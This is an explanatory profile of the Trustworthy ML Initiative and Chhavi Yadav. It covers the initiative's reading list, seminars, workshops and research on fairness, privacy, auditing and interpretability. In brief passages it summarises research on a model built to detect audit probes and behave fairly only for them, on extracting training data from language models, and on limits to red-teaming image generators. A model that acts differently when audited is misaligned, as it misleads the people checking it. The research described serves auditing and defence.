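# Chhavi Yadav and the Trustworthy ML Initiative: seminars, reading groups and workshops

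## Why the initiative was founded in 2020, and what it offered newcomers

The Trustworthy ML Initiative is a volunteer network of machine-learning researchers who work on making models explainable, fair, private, causal and robust as well as accurate. Its organizers launched it in October 2020, particularly for newcomers to the field, with a website, a reading list and a series of online seminars. The University of British Columbia and the Japanese research institute RIKEN run separate programmes that also use the short name TrustML.

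Chhavi Yadav, one of the nine people who signed the launch announcement, was then a computer science student at UC San Diego. Her PhD advisor, Kamalika Chaudhuri, signed it too. On 30 May 2025 Yadav wrote on Bluesky that she had defended her thesis that day. By April 2026 her homepage listed a postdoctoral post in the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University and a fellowship at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, a centre for theoretical computer science. The postdoctoral post was still current in July 2026, when *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper she co-wrote, listed Carnegie Mellon as her address. The fellowship may well have ended, because *Simons-Berkeley Research Fellowships for Spring 2026* (Kannan, 2025) tied the institute's research fellowships to semester-long programmes. The only programme that spring was on federated and collaborative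 learning, in which several organizations train a model together without pooling their data. Yadav had a 2026 paper on that subject, so her fellowship was plausibly part of that programme, though her homepage gives no dates for it.

### Five demands on a loan model

Suppose a bank trains a model on its past loans to predict which applicants will repay. The model can have high accuracy, meaning a large share of its predictions turn out right, and still be unfit for use.

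When a bank uses a model to decide on loans, an applicant it refuses may ask why. If the model is inherently interpretable, such as a short decision tree or a one-page points score, a loan officer can read the reason directly from it. If the model is a large neural network, the bank needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces by examining the decision afterwards. That method might identify existing debt as the most important factor, but its explanation may not match what the network computed. Explainability covers both approaches, and researchers disagree about whether post-hoc explanations are good enough for decisions of this kind.

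Fairness concerns who bears a model's mistakes. Suppose a model refuses 50 of every 1,000 loan applicants who would have repaid in one group, and 150 of every 1,000 in another. One well-known definition of fairness, "equality of opportunity", requires those two rates to match. In the abstract of a talk for the Trustworthy ML Initiative, Steven Wu of Carnegie Mellon put the number of technical definitions in the dozens, and some of them conflict. For example, a bank might want a score of 80% to mean an 80% chance of repayment in both groups. It might also want people who repay to have the same average score in both groups, and the same for people who default. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that no score can do all of this when the groups repay at different rates, unless it predicts perfectly.

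Privacy is about the past borrowers whose records trained the model. Differential privacy, the main formal approach, limits how much a published result can reveal about any one of them. It compares two runs of the same randomized procedure M, one on a dataset D and one on a dataset D′ that differs from D by one person's record. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

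Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. With ε at 0.1, one borrower's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. If the bank wants to publish how many borrowers in a town defaulted, one person can change that count by at most one. Random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, here 10, is therefore enough. The published figure will be off by ten on average, which hardly matters for a city and makes the number useless for a village.

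Causal questions come up when the bank wants to act on what the model has found. Applicants with several credit cards may default more often, but the bank can't tell from this whether closing a card would make anyone more likely to repay. The bank also sees repayment only for people it lent to, so it has no direct record of how the applicants it refused would have behaved, although the fairness example above implicitly assumed that it had one.

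The fifth property is robustness, a model's ability to keep working when inputs are manipulated or differ from its training data. In another abstract for the Trustworthy ML Initiative, Percy Liang of Stanford described models that are accurate on average but get much worse when someone attacks the inputs, when they are tested on a minority group, or when the world changes. For the bank, an attack might be an applicant shuffling debts between accounts until the model approves the application, and a change in the world might be a recession. Poor performance on a minority group is hard to tell apart from a fairness problem.

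That kind of overlap is a good reason to study the five together. Matt Kusner and colleagues, for example, defined fairness causally in 2017, calling a decision fair if it would have been the same had the applicant belonged to a different group. There is also legal pressure. In *The Mainstays of Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Yadav (2025) cited the European Union's data protection law and President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, as sources of demands for explainability, privacy and fairness. Yadav, who did her PhD in the field, also wrote that most technical methods that claim to meet such demands "are brittle and often fail at the task in hand". Her paper is a two-page summary, so the evidence for that claim has to come from the individual papers.

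### The launch message

Lakkaraju, Hooker and colleagues announced the initiative by email to research mailing lists shortly before the first seminar, on 29 October 2020. They wrote that the spread of machine learning into real-world use had drawn in researchers from fields as varied as computer science, health policy and law. This growth, they said, had also caused problems. There was too much to read, early-career researchers struggled to get their work noticed, and the barriers to entry were rising daily because newcomers faced "an overwhelming amount of prior work without a clear roadmap".

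The message includes no figures to support this. The initiative's reading list offers some evidence for the complaint about volume. The list is selective, but its advanced part alone has roughly seventy research papers, from journals of law, economics and epidemiology as well as computer science conferences.

The organizers set four goals:

- give newcomers easy access to the field's basic resources
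- give early-career researchers a platform to show and spread their work
- encourage discussion and debate about the latest research
- build a community of researchers and practitioners

The organizers acted on each goal fairly soon. The reading list served the first, and short "Rising Star" talks by students in the seminar series served the second. The organizers also ran a Twitter account that shared new work. In December 2020 they held a social at the NeurIPS conference with mentoring in small groups. The Trustworthy ML Initiative's *In ML we trust* (2020) advertised it to both beginners and seasoned researchers. The stated goals varied somewhat. On the Trustworthy ML Initiative's *trustworthy ml resources*, a companion site, the last two are to keep readers up to date with current research and to highlight trustworthy research at conferences, which is closer to a news service than to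 a forum.

The Trustworthy ML Initiative describes itself on its homepage as complementary to three existing research meetings: FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency; AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society; and FORC, a symposium on the foundations of responsible computing. The description is reasonable, because conferences mainly serve people who already have a paper to present, while a student who had yet to choose a topic could use the initiative's free reading list or watch its seminars online.

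Nine people signed the message, "on behalf of" the organizers and advisors:

| Signatory | Affiliation in October 2020 |
|---|---|
| Jaydeep Borkar | Pune University |
| Kamalika Chaudhuri | UC San Diego |
| Tom Dietterich | Oregon State University |
| Sara Hooker | Google Brain |
| Hima Lakkaraju | Harvard |
| Subho Majumdar | AT&T Labs Research |
| Sarah Tan | Facebook |
| Kush Varshney | IBM Research |
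| Chhavi Yadav | UC San Diego |

The signatories did not separate organizers from advisors or say who did what. A short Stanford HAI biography credits Himabindu Lakkaraju with co-founding the initiative. Yadav describes a more limited role on her homepage: "I also organize events at The Trustworthy ML Initiative."

### The reading list

The Trustworthy ML Initiative divides its reading list into two tiers. The introductory tier offers tutorials, textbooks and course pages as "gentle introductions to high-level concepts". The advanced tier contains influential research papers on specific topics. The initiative's organizers say the list is not exhaustive and invite readers to email them about anything missing.

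The Trustworthy ML Initiative's *fundamentals* page groups its introductory material under six headings: general, interpretability and explainability, fairness, adversarial machine learning, privacy, and causality. The general section includes Nicolas Papernot's talk "What does it mean for ML to be trustworthy?", a course that Chaudhuri taught at UC San Diego, and *The Ethical Algorithm*, a book by Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth. The advanced papers follow the same order, with privacy and causality taking the most space. The page covers robustness more narrowly than the definition suggests, because nearly all the papers in that group deal with deliberate attacks on a model's inputs. A reader worried about the recession in the loan example would find little there.

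A beginner interested in explanations could start with Been Kim's recorded talk "Interpretability – now what?" and go on to Cynthia Rudin's 2019 article "Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions". The first paper in the advanced tier, published in 2016 by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, introduced LIME, a method of the kind Rudin argued against. To explain one refused loan, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application and has the model score each of them. It then fits a simple formula to the scores, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and uses the formula's weights as the explanation.

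"Fooling LIME and SHAP", a 2020 paper by Dylan Slack and colleagues, including Lakkaraju, appears further down. SHAP is a method related to LIME. The altered copies often look unlike any real applicant, so a dishonest bank could build a model that detects them and gives unbiased results for them, while discriminating against real applicants. Anyone who reads these in order will learn about a method, the case against using it and an attack that breaks it, and will have a fair idea of what Yadav later meant by "brittle".

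The privacy readings get harder more quickly. A newcomer might start with a primer on differential privacy that Kobbi Nissim and colleagues wrote for non-technical readers. The first privacy paper in the advanced tier is the 2006 work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues that set out how to calculate the noise a result needs, the method used for the town's default count above. The second is a 2016 paper by Martín Abadi and colleagues, who applied the idea to training neural networks. They limited how much any single example could change the model at each step, then added noise to the combined change. To get from the primer to these papers, a reader would need probability theory and probably one of the six university courses on the list.

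The list only partly answers the complaint about a missing roadmap. Sorting by subject and difficulty helps someone facing thousands of papers, but each entry is a bare citation, with no note on why the work matters, what it assumes or what to read next. A beginner would have to work out the two routes above alone. The selection also reflects the people involved, since five of the nine signatories (Lakkaraju, Hooker, Tan, Chaudhuri and Varshney) have work of their own on the list. That is to be expected when experts in the field run the project, though a newcomer might not notice it.

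The bigger limitation of the Trustworthy ML Initiative's list is its age. Its newest dated entries are from 2020. They include the Slack paper, a critique of SHAP-style explanations by Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues, a tutorial by Timnit Gebru and Emily Denton on fairness in computer vision, and Gautam Kamath's autumn 2020 course on private data analysis. Varshney's textbook is listed without a date. According to the *fundamentals* page, the organizers update the list regularly, which is hard to reconcile with those dates. They did keep editing other parts of the site. The homepage shows affiliations with Meta, the name Facebook's parent company took in October 2021, and with Cohere For AI, which opened in 2022.

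A newcomer in 2026 would find nothing on the list about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents. The nearest entries are a 2016 paper on gender bias in word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", also from 2016. The gap already existed at the launch, five months after OpenAI published GPT-3. The list also has nothing on training models from human feedback, on prompts that trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules, or on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the internal parts of a neural network compute.

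Yadav's recent papers suggest how much the field has changed. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) studies language models that grade other models' answers, a common practice with known biases. Earlier researchers had mostly tested for biases they already suspected. Wedgwood and colleagues looked for unknown ones, using more than 27,000 pairs of answers and the verdicts of three models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal representation of a text into many separate features. These features were much easier to interpret than those from alternative methods and predicted the verdicts about as well. A reader of the 2020 list would recognize the aim from a 2018 paper on it, which tests how far human concepts influence an image classifier, but would find the tools and the object of study new.

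The paper by Kale and colleagues is even further from the list. It concerns people who use image generators to produce child sexual abuse material. Developers normally look for dangerous behaviour by red teaming, which means trying to provoke it before release, but in the United States it is illegal to generate this material even as a test. Kale and colleagues set out 15 open problems that follow from such limits. One is how to stop users from retraining a freely downloadable model for this purpose when the researchers designing the safeguard cannot lawfully hold the data those users would train on. The closest papers on the 2020 list are about adversarial attacks, in which the attacker typically alters an input to make a classifier give the wrong answer, without changing the model.

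The Trustworthy ML Initiative's live events stayed more current than its reading list. In October 2022, it opened an online symposium with a panel on "Trustworthy ML in a Time of Large Pre-trained Models".

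## Seminars, reading groups and symposiums from 2020 onward

Percy Liang gave the Trustworthy ML Initiative's first seminar on Thursday 29 October 2020. In the launch message, Lakkaraju and colleagues announced it as the first in a fortnightly series and listed the starting time in Addis Ababa, London and the US west coast. Speakers presented over Zoom, usually with a YouTube live stream, and the audience could stay for a discussion.

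The organizers nearly kept to that pace. The Trustworthy ML Initiative's recordings page lists 24 sessions with 29 talks. Most of the dates come from AIhub, a website that keeps a calendar of free AI seminars. Its *Seminars 2020-2021* covers all but two of the sessions, ending with Nicholas Carlini's on 11 November 2021. A strictly fortnightly series would have reached 28 sessions by then. Three sessions have no recording, including one on the practical problems of deploying trustworthy ML in industry.

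Five of the sessions were for Rising Stars and had two speakers each. Nine of the ten speakers were PhD students, and the tenth, Arpita Biswas, had just finished a doctorate. The ten gave a third of the talks, although the series could also attract well-known professors. Some came from universities in India and Brazil. On 4 March 2021, for example, Victor Farias of the Universidade Federal do Ceará shared a session with Shibani Santurkar of MIT.

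Yadav gave none of the 29 talks. The recordings page lists the speakers but no hosts, so there is no public record of what she did for the seminars, if anything.

### What the speakers covered

About a third of the talks covered robustness, and most of those focused on models given unfamiliar data. The reading list is weak on this subject. Only three talks were mainly about privacy.

Liang wrote in the abstract that the usual approach of using more data and bigger models works very well for average accuracy but sometimes fails on data unlike the training set. This is partly because an average can hide low accuracy on a small group. Suppose a bank has 900 salaried borrowers and 100 self-employed ones. Model A predicts correctly for 95% of the salaried and 60% of the self-employed, or 91.5% overall. Model B predicts correctly for 97% and 50%, or 92.3% overall. Ordinary training favours B, although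 it does no better than chance on the self-employed. If half of next year's applicants are self-employed, B's accuracy will drop to 73.5% and A's to 77.5%.

Shiori Sagawa, a student of Liang's, presented distributionally robust optimization as one remedy in a Rising Star talk on 19 August 2021. The method trains a model to do as well as possible on the group where it does worst, so it would favour A. Sagawa combined it with limits on the model's complexity, because a very large model can fit every training example perfectly, which leaves no worst group to improve. Sagawa also introduced WILDS, a collection of ten datasets in which the data change in ways that happen in practice, and reported that existing methods failed to prevent the resulting loss of accuracy. Liang's abstract of ten months earlier was more optimistic. It named some tools that had "reliably delivered promising results",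 including robust self-training, in which a model labels extra examples itself and then learns from them.

Biswas spoke on 12 November 2020 about platforms such as Amazon and Spotify, which have customers on one side and producers on the other. These platforms usually choose recommendations to please customers, which can leave some producers with hardly any exposure. Suppose four customers each see two of four products, A to D, each from a different seller, and everyone likes A and B best. If the platform considers only customers, it shows A and B to everybody, and nobody buys C or D. It could give every seller two showings by recommending A and B to the first two customers and C and D to the other two, but then the other two see neither of their favourites. A better solution is to show the four customers A and C, A and D, B and C, and B and D. Each seller still gets two showings, and each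 customer sees one favourite.

It's easy to find this by hand for four customers, but there are already 1,296 ways to assign the products, and each extra customer multiplies that number by six. Biswas's main contribution was an algorithm that solves such problems in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the platform. The abstract mentions allocating places on university courses as another use. The platform, or perhaps a regulator, has to decide how much exposure a producer deserves, because the algorithm can't determine that.

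Two talks in 2021 discussed how many different models can perform about equally well on the same data. On 13 May, Alexander D'Amour of Google Brain explained that the same training process can produce many models that score equally well in testing but behave very differently in use. On 8 July, Cynthia Rudin presented this abundance of models as an opportunity, because if a dataset allows many almost equally accurate models, some of them are probably simple enough for people to understand.

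The seminars covered language models, which the reading list never did. In the closing talk, Carlini showed that one can extract individual training examples from a language model, and that many of the defences people had tried were easy to break.

### The 2020 social and the 2021 anniversary

The organizers' first event outside the series was a two-hour social at NeurIPS on 9 December 2020. According to the Trustworthy ML Initiative's timetable, it had a 40-minute panel on using trustworthy ML "in the wild", with Besmira Nushi of Microsoft Research, Kush Varshney and Tom Dietterich. The panelists then mentored people for 25 minutes in breakout rooms, and participants could move freely between the rooms.

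In the proposal that NeurIPS published, the organizers had planned to fill the second hour with trivia and games such as "trustworthy scrabble", with no mentoring. Adding mentoring was good for newcomers, although 25 minutes is short and only people registered for the conference could attend. Yadav does not appear in the programme.

The Trustworthy ML Initiative celebrated its first anniversary on 28 October 2021 with an event it called an "un-symposium", held with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. It began with a panel on interdisciplinary research, followed by a "townhall" on the difficulties of applying trustworthy ML in industry, with speakers from EleutherAI, Facebook and Amazon. A social with five breakout rooms followed. The programme lists Yadav and Masa Sweidan of McGill University as hosts of the room on interpretability. The others covered fairness, causal inference, robustness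 to unfamiliar data, and whether unfairness is a security risk.

The schedule allowed 45 minutes for the rooms, and the organizers did not stream them. Yadav's job was presumably to keep the attendees talking, which is useful but leaves no record to assess.

### Reading groups and mentoring in 2022

In 2022 the organizers replaced the seminars with reading groups and mentoring events. They seem to have decided this late. AIhub's calendar still listed a talk by Been Kim of Google Brain on 20 January 2022, and AIhub's *Seminars 2022* lists Rising Star sessions on 3 March and 28 April with speakers "to be confirmed". The initiative's own pages don't mention any of these events, so they probably never took place.

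The Trustworthy ML Initiative lists nine reading groups and two mentoring events under the new format. Hima Lakkaraju moderated both mentoring events, a panel of five professors on research and work-life balance in tenure-track jobs and a conversation with Rudin about her career. The reading groups had a "special focus on newcomers". Five of the nine were about causality, which had been the main subject of very few seminars.

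In six of the groups, the paper's lead author supplied a summary beforehand and joined the discussion. There may have been a seventh, since AIhub lists Yixin Wang as the speaker on 17 March 2022, when the group was due to read a paper by Wang and Michael Jordan.

Kevin Xia of Columbia University discussed "The Causal-Neural Connection". Neural networks can imitate almost any function, but according to Xia's summary, a network trained only on observational data cannot predict the effects of interventions, even with unlimited data and perfect training.

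The bank's puzzle about credit cards is a simple case. Suppose 20% of borrowers with many cards default, compared with 5% of everyone else. The cards may tempt people into debt, or people who are short of money may take out more cards and also default more often. The bank's records could look identical either way, and a network trained on them would make identical predictions, but closing a card would help only if the cards tempt people into debt.

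Xia and coauthors therefore give the network a causal graph, a diagram of what can affect what. Their algorithm first checks whether the graph and the data together are enough to answer the question and, if they are, estimates the answer. Somebody has to supply the graph, though, and it might be wrong.

In a reading group, a newcomer could put that objection to Xia directly. The summaries also explained in a few plain paragraphs why a paper matters, which the reading list does not do. Authors could benefit too. Yonghan Jung of Purdue University, who brought two papers on estimating causal effects, hoped to discuss how they might be useful for trustworthy AI. The organizers did not record any of the nine discussions, which may have made it easier to ask basic questions, but anyone who missed a session has only the summary.

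### The October 2022 symposium

The initiative held its second symposium online on 27 October 2022. The opening panel was on trustworthy ML "in a Time of Large Pre-trained Models", meaning models that a company trains once on a huge amount of data and that others then adapt to their own purposes. Sara Hooker moderated, and the programme lists panelists from Hugging Face, Google Brain, ETH Zurich and Meta. The panel took place about five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

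For the next session, on the future of the field, the organizers invited anyone to propose an idea on a single slide and lead a 15-minute discussion of it. Three people did, including Subho Majumdar, who had signed the launch message. He asked whether the field should adopt bug bounties, which are rewards software companies pay to outsiders who find flaws.

Five young researchers, including Yadav, then gave ten-minute talks. Hers was titled "A Learning-Theoretic Framework for Certified Auditing with Explanations". Of the events the initiative is known to have held in 2022, this session was the closest to a Rising Star session.

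### Auditing a model through its explanations

The talk evidently came from a project with Michal Moshkovitz and Yadav's advisor, Kamalika Chaudhuri. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) asked whether explanations can help an outsider check a model that its owner keeps secret. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published a version in 2024.

In their setting, an auditor sends the owner made-up applications, and the owner returns a decision and an explanation for each. The auditor wants to know whether the model is sensitive to a particular feature, meaning that changing this feature alone could change some decision. One of their examples is a loan model that uses home zipcode, which can stand in for race even when race is not in the data.

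Without explanations, the auditor can try random pairs of applications that differ only in zipcode. If the zipcode changes the decision in 1% of such pairs, the auditor needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of detecting it. Yadav and colleagues proved that with the right kind of explanation, a single query is enough to give a certain answer for a linear classifier.

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The explanation has to be a counterfactual, which here means the closest possible application that would have received the opposite decision. Suppose the bank scores each applicant's income and neighbourhood on a numerical scale, and approves a loan if

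4 × income + 3 × neighbourhood ≥ 50

An applicant with 5 on both has a total of 35, and the bank refuses. The closest application it would approve has an income of 7.4 and a neighbourhood score of 6.8. The neighbourhood score has changed, so the auditor knows the model uses it. If the rule were 4 × income ≥ 32 instead, the closest approved application would have an income of 8 and the same neighbourhood score of 5, and the auditor could clear the model.

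This works because the boundary between approval and refusal is flat. The shortest route to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so each feature changes in proportion to its weight (here by 2.4 and 1.8, for weights of 4 and 3). A feature with no weight doesn't change. The direction is the same wherever the auditor starts, so one query is enough.

Other explanations helped less. An "anchor" describes a region around the applicant in which the decision stays the same. In the worst case, it gives no more information than the decision alone, but in an experiment on census data with typical anchors, Yadav and colleagues needed fewer than half as many queries to estimate a linear model's weights. For decision trees, they used the path that an application takes through the tree. The number of queries can grow with the size of the tree, but the average was much lower. On a credit-default dataset,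 checking whether a tree with 1,030 nodes used the applicant's sex took 54 queries on average, compared with 905 for random testing.

The one-query result depends heavily on the bank's cooperation. The auditor has to know that the model is linear, and the explanations have to be honest. Yadav and colleagues acknowledged that if the owner answers every query from a different model, the auditor cannot detect this. They suggested having a trusted third party hold the model. Checking that a counterfactual is the closest one can also be very hard for some kinds of model.

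The test could fail even if the bank is honest. Many people would say that a helpful explanation should suggest only things the applicant can change, and few can move house to get a loan. A bank that followed this advice would leave the neighbourhood out of every counterfactual, and a model that depends on the neighbourhood would pass the test. Counterfactuals also conflict with secrecy, because the changes of 2.4 and 1.8 reveal the ratio of the bank's weights. Yadav and colleagues proposed cryptographic proofs to avoid this and left them for future work.

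### How many people it reached, and whether it is still active

There is very little evidence about the size of the audience. In 2022, the events page listed a limit of 100 Zoom participants, first come, first served, and directed everyone else to the YouTube stream. The limit doesn't show how often attendance came near 100. The Trustworthy ML Initiative gives no figures for its mailing list, YouTube channel or Twitter account, and no dated counts of YouTube views, followers or subscribers are available either.

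Outside listings show at least that people could find the seminars. The earliest is AIhub's *Recent and forthcoming machine learning and AI seminars*, published on 17 December 2020, which included four of the initiative's sessions alongside those of universities such as Princeton and Oxford. AIhub kept listing the series for more than a year, and its last entry is the Rising Star session planned for 28 April 2022. That date is a poor guide to when the initiative's activity stopped, because AIhub did not list the symposium that October.

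The symposium is the Trustworthy ML Initiative's last publicly recorded event. The initiative's homepage was online in June 2026, but its text still read "we are launching", and the affiliations listed there matched those in the 2022 programme. The initiative may have continued less visibly, for example through its mailing list or the Discord channel it was using in 2022, but it has most likely organized no events since late 2022.

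## The NeurIPS 2024 workshop on interpretable AI

Yadav, Chaudhuri and Lakkaraju, who had all signed the initiative's launch message, were among the eleven organizers of "Interpretable AI: Past, Present and Future", a one-day workshop at the NeurIPS conference in Vancouver on 15 December 2024. It took place two years after the initiative's last recorded symposium. Neither the call for papers nor the conference's pages mention the Trustworthy ML Initiative, so the workshop was most likely a separate project.

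Yadav already knew the subject, having hosted the initiative's breakout room on interpretability in 2021 and spoken about explanations in 2022. NeurIPS (2024) described the workshop as the second in a series, after "XAI in Action" (XAI is short for explainable AI) at the 2023 conference. The organizers had added three people to their core team, so eight of the eleven, probably including Yadav, had worked together the year before.

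The workshop's organizers had to compete for a place. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops*, Salim, Han and colleagues (2024) reported accepting 56 of 204 proposals (27%). They wanted a balance between research areas and had more strong proposals on large language models than they could take. The interpretable AI workshop may have suited that balance because it covered decision trees as well as language models.

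### Tracks, papers and programme

Yadav (2024), in *[CFP] NeurIPS'24 Workshop*, invited submissions through the ML News mailing list on 18 August, twelve days before the deadline. There were three tracks. The main track took papers of up to six pages, including exploratory work with only initial results, and reviewing was double-blind. The second was for papers that a journal or conference had already accepted. These skipped peer review, and the area chairs judged only whether the topic suited the workshop. The third was for position papers on the state of the field.

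The workshop had no formal proceedings, so authors could publish the same work elsewhere later. This is normal for a workshop and useful for students who want early comments, but it means that acceptance is weaker evidence of a paper's quality than acceptance at the main conference.

NeurIPS's *Interpretable AI* page lists 30 accepted papers but omits at least one, a paper on image classification whose author announced its acceptance in *IAI Workshop @ NeurIPS 2024 paper accepted* (2024). A journal had already published that paper, so the page may also omit other papers from the second track.

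The one-day workshop had five invited talks, two half-hour sessions of talks on accepted papers, two poster sessions and a panel. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University and Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research opened by arguing for simple models. Jiaxin Zhang of Intuit and Tong Wang of Yale spoke after lunch, and Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, gave the last invited talk. The organizers also promised research roundtables to help people meet, but the timetable doesn't list any.

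Chaudhuri moderated the panel, and NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2024) page lists the panelists as Rudin, Caruana, David Bau and Victor Veitch. Bau and Veitch both study the internals of language models, so the panel included people from each camp. Nanda was not on it. Yadav does not appear on the timetable, but she wrote on her homepage that she would present two of her papers at other NeurIPS workshops.

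### A points score beside a neural network

In their description of the workshop, the organizers argued that post-hoc explanations may be unfaithful, so it is essential to design models that give "truthful and complete explanations by default". They acknowledged that researchers working on very large models had instead added interpretable parts to networks that nobody can fully understand, or tried to work out what the existing parts do.

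Suppose a bank gives a loan applicant 3 points for a missed payment in the past year, 3 for debts above half of annual income, and 1 for less than a year in the current job. It refuses anyone with 5 points or more. An applicant with a missed payment, large debts and a steady job has 6 points. The loan officer can see exactly why the bank refused, and can tell the applicant that paying down the debts would cut the score to 3, which is low enough to get the loan.

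Now suppose the bank uses a neural network instead, and refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 20%. To keep the sums small, let the network's answer depend on only two facts:

| Missed payment | Large debts | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5% |
| Yes | No | 10% |
| No | Yes | 10% |
| Yes | Yes | 40% |

The bank's staff can't see this table, so they use a post-hoc method that, like LIME, fits a simple formula to the network's outputs. Large debts add 5 percentage points to the risk for someone with no missed payment and 30 for someone with one. The formula gives each fact a single weight, so if all four cases count equally, large debts get the average, 17.5 points. The applicant would conclude that paying down the debts would reduce the risk from 40% to 22.5%, which is still too high, but the network's estimate would fall to 10% and the bank would approve the loan.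 LIME gives more weight to similar cases, which would reduce the error but not remove it.

A researcher in mechanistic interpretability would look inside the network for whatever adds the extra 25 points when both facts are present. In his July talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda (2024) compared this work to recovering a program's logic from its compiled form, which a computer can run but people can't easily read. The field's core hypothesis, he said, is that models learn algorithms people can understand, but have no incentive to make them legible. He had tested this on a small model by studying its weights, and recovered the trigonometry-based algorithm it had found. That is good evidence that the approach can work, but the model was tiny compared with a chatbot.

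### The case for simple models

In *The Unexpected Success of GlassBox Learning with Tabular Data*, Caruana (2024) said that, contrary to common belief, a model simple enough to read apparently need not be less accurate on tabular data (data in rows and columns, like the bank's loan records). He added that these models, which he calls "glassbox" models, are easier to correct and make bias easier to find. In his best-known example, a model learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, because hospitals had given them more intensive care. Doctors can find and delete that rule in a glassbox model, but might never notice it in a neural network.

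In the abstract of *The Marriage of Noise and Simplicity*, Rudin explains why simple models do so well by pointing to noise, the part of an outcome that the data can't predict. For example, a borrower with a perfect record may lose a job, and one with a terrible record may inherit a house.

The mathematics is easy to follow in a simple case. Suppose a model makes errors at rate e, and chance then reverses each outcome with probability ρ. The model's new error rate is

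ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

so the gap between any two models shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ρ. Say a tree with 50 end points, or leaves, is wrong 10% of the time and a tree with 5 leaves 14% of the time. If chance reverses a quarter of the outcomes, the rates become 30% and 32%, and the big tree's advantage falls from four percentage points to two. Now suppose the training method charges a tree 0.05 points per leaf, to discourage needless detail. The big tree pays 2.25 points more than the small one. Without the noise it was still the better choice, and with the noise it is not.

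The slides for the underlying paper, *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, by Boner, Chen and colleagues, give results for real data. On four credit datasets, trees with four or five leaves were as accurate as black-box models. On four datasets about reoffending, the trees needed five to ten leaves. Lesia Semenova, one of the workshop's organizers, co-wrote the paper.

This is a strong reason for the bank to at least try a small tree before paying for a network. It may not hold for every table of data, and in some benchmark comparisons deep networks beat older methods on average. It is also little help to anyone who needs a model to write or translate text, because nobody has built a small tree that can do that.

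In another accepted paper, *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan et al. (2024) studied the general question of when a small tree can stand in for a complicated model. They proved that if we can give even a slightly useful limit in advance on how complex the trees need to be, then trees of some fixed complexity are enough, whatever the data and however close the match has to be. Those trees could still be far too large for anyone to read.

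People may not make better decisions with a model they can read, either. In *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024) compared the decisions people made with a black-box model and with an interpretable one, accounting for what each person already believed to distinguish sensible trust in the model from too much. They found that people could rely too heavily on interpretable models, and that how much they did so varied between models most researchers would call equally interpretable. They concluded that transparency is currently "counterproductive" for getting people to trust models appropriately. The loan officer with the points score may stop thinking about the applicant. This weakens the assumption that a readable model is automatically safer, but it doesn't favor post-hoc explanations, which could have the same effect and also be wrong.

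### What a sparse autoencoder does

At the workshop, Nanda discussed what was then the most popular tool in mechanistic interpretability. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. Models represent far more concepts than there are numbers in the list by letting the concepts overlap, so a single number may respond to several unrelated things, which makes it harder to interpret.

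A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It first converts the activations a into a much longer list f, and then uses f to rebuild the original:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The W's and b's are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and σ typically replaces negative values with zero. The entries of f are called latents. Training rewards the autoencoder for making â close to a and, in the standard version, penalizes it for using many latents at once. Each word should then activate only a few latents, and researchers hope that each latent will match one concept. They can test a latent by changing its value. According to *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a researcher's account of the method's rise and fall, Anthropic increased the value of a "Golden Gate" latent in its Claude model, which then talked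 about the bridge constantly.

In the abstract of *Sparse Autoencoders*, Nanda (2024) promised to assess how well the method had worked over the past year and what its biggest problems were, but gave no conclusions. In March 2025, his team announced that it was making sparse autoencoders a lower priority, after simpler methods had done better at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts.

### The latent that missed "short"

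James Wilken-Smith, Tomáš Dulka, David Chanin, Hardik Bhatnagar and Joseph Bloom had a paper at the workshop on one of the problems. In *A is for Absorption*, a longer version with a sixth author, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) asked whether a latent that seems to stand for a concept is active every time the concept is present. They used the first letter of a word, a concept for which the right answer is never in doubt.

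They used Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and hundreds of ready-made autoencoders with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. They gave the model prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded its activations for the last word in the list. As a benchmark, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples to predict the letter directly from the activations. They found the latent that best matched each letter.

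No autoencoder did as well as the probes. In one autoencoder, a latent for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, and a perfect score is 1. The latent was active for most words beginning with S but not for "short". A different latent, which responded to variants of the word "short", was active instead.

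Chanin and colleagues checked whether this second latent also carried the information about the letter. Setting it to zero affected the model's spelling of "short" far more than removing any other latent did. When they first removed the part of the latent pointing in the "starts with S" direction, removing the rest had no significant effect. The specific latent had "absorbed" the general one, so they named the problem feature absorption.

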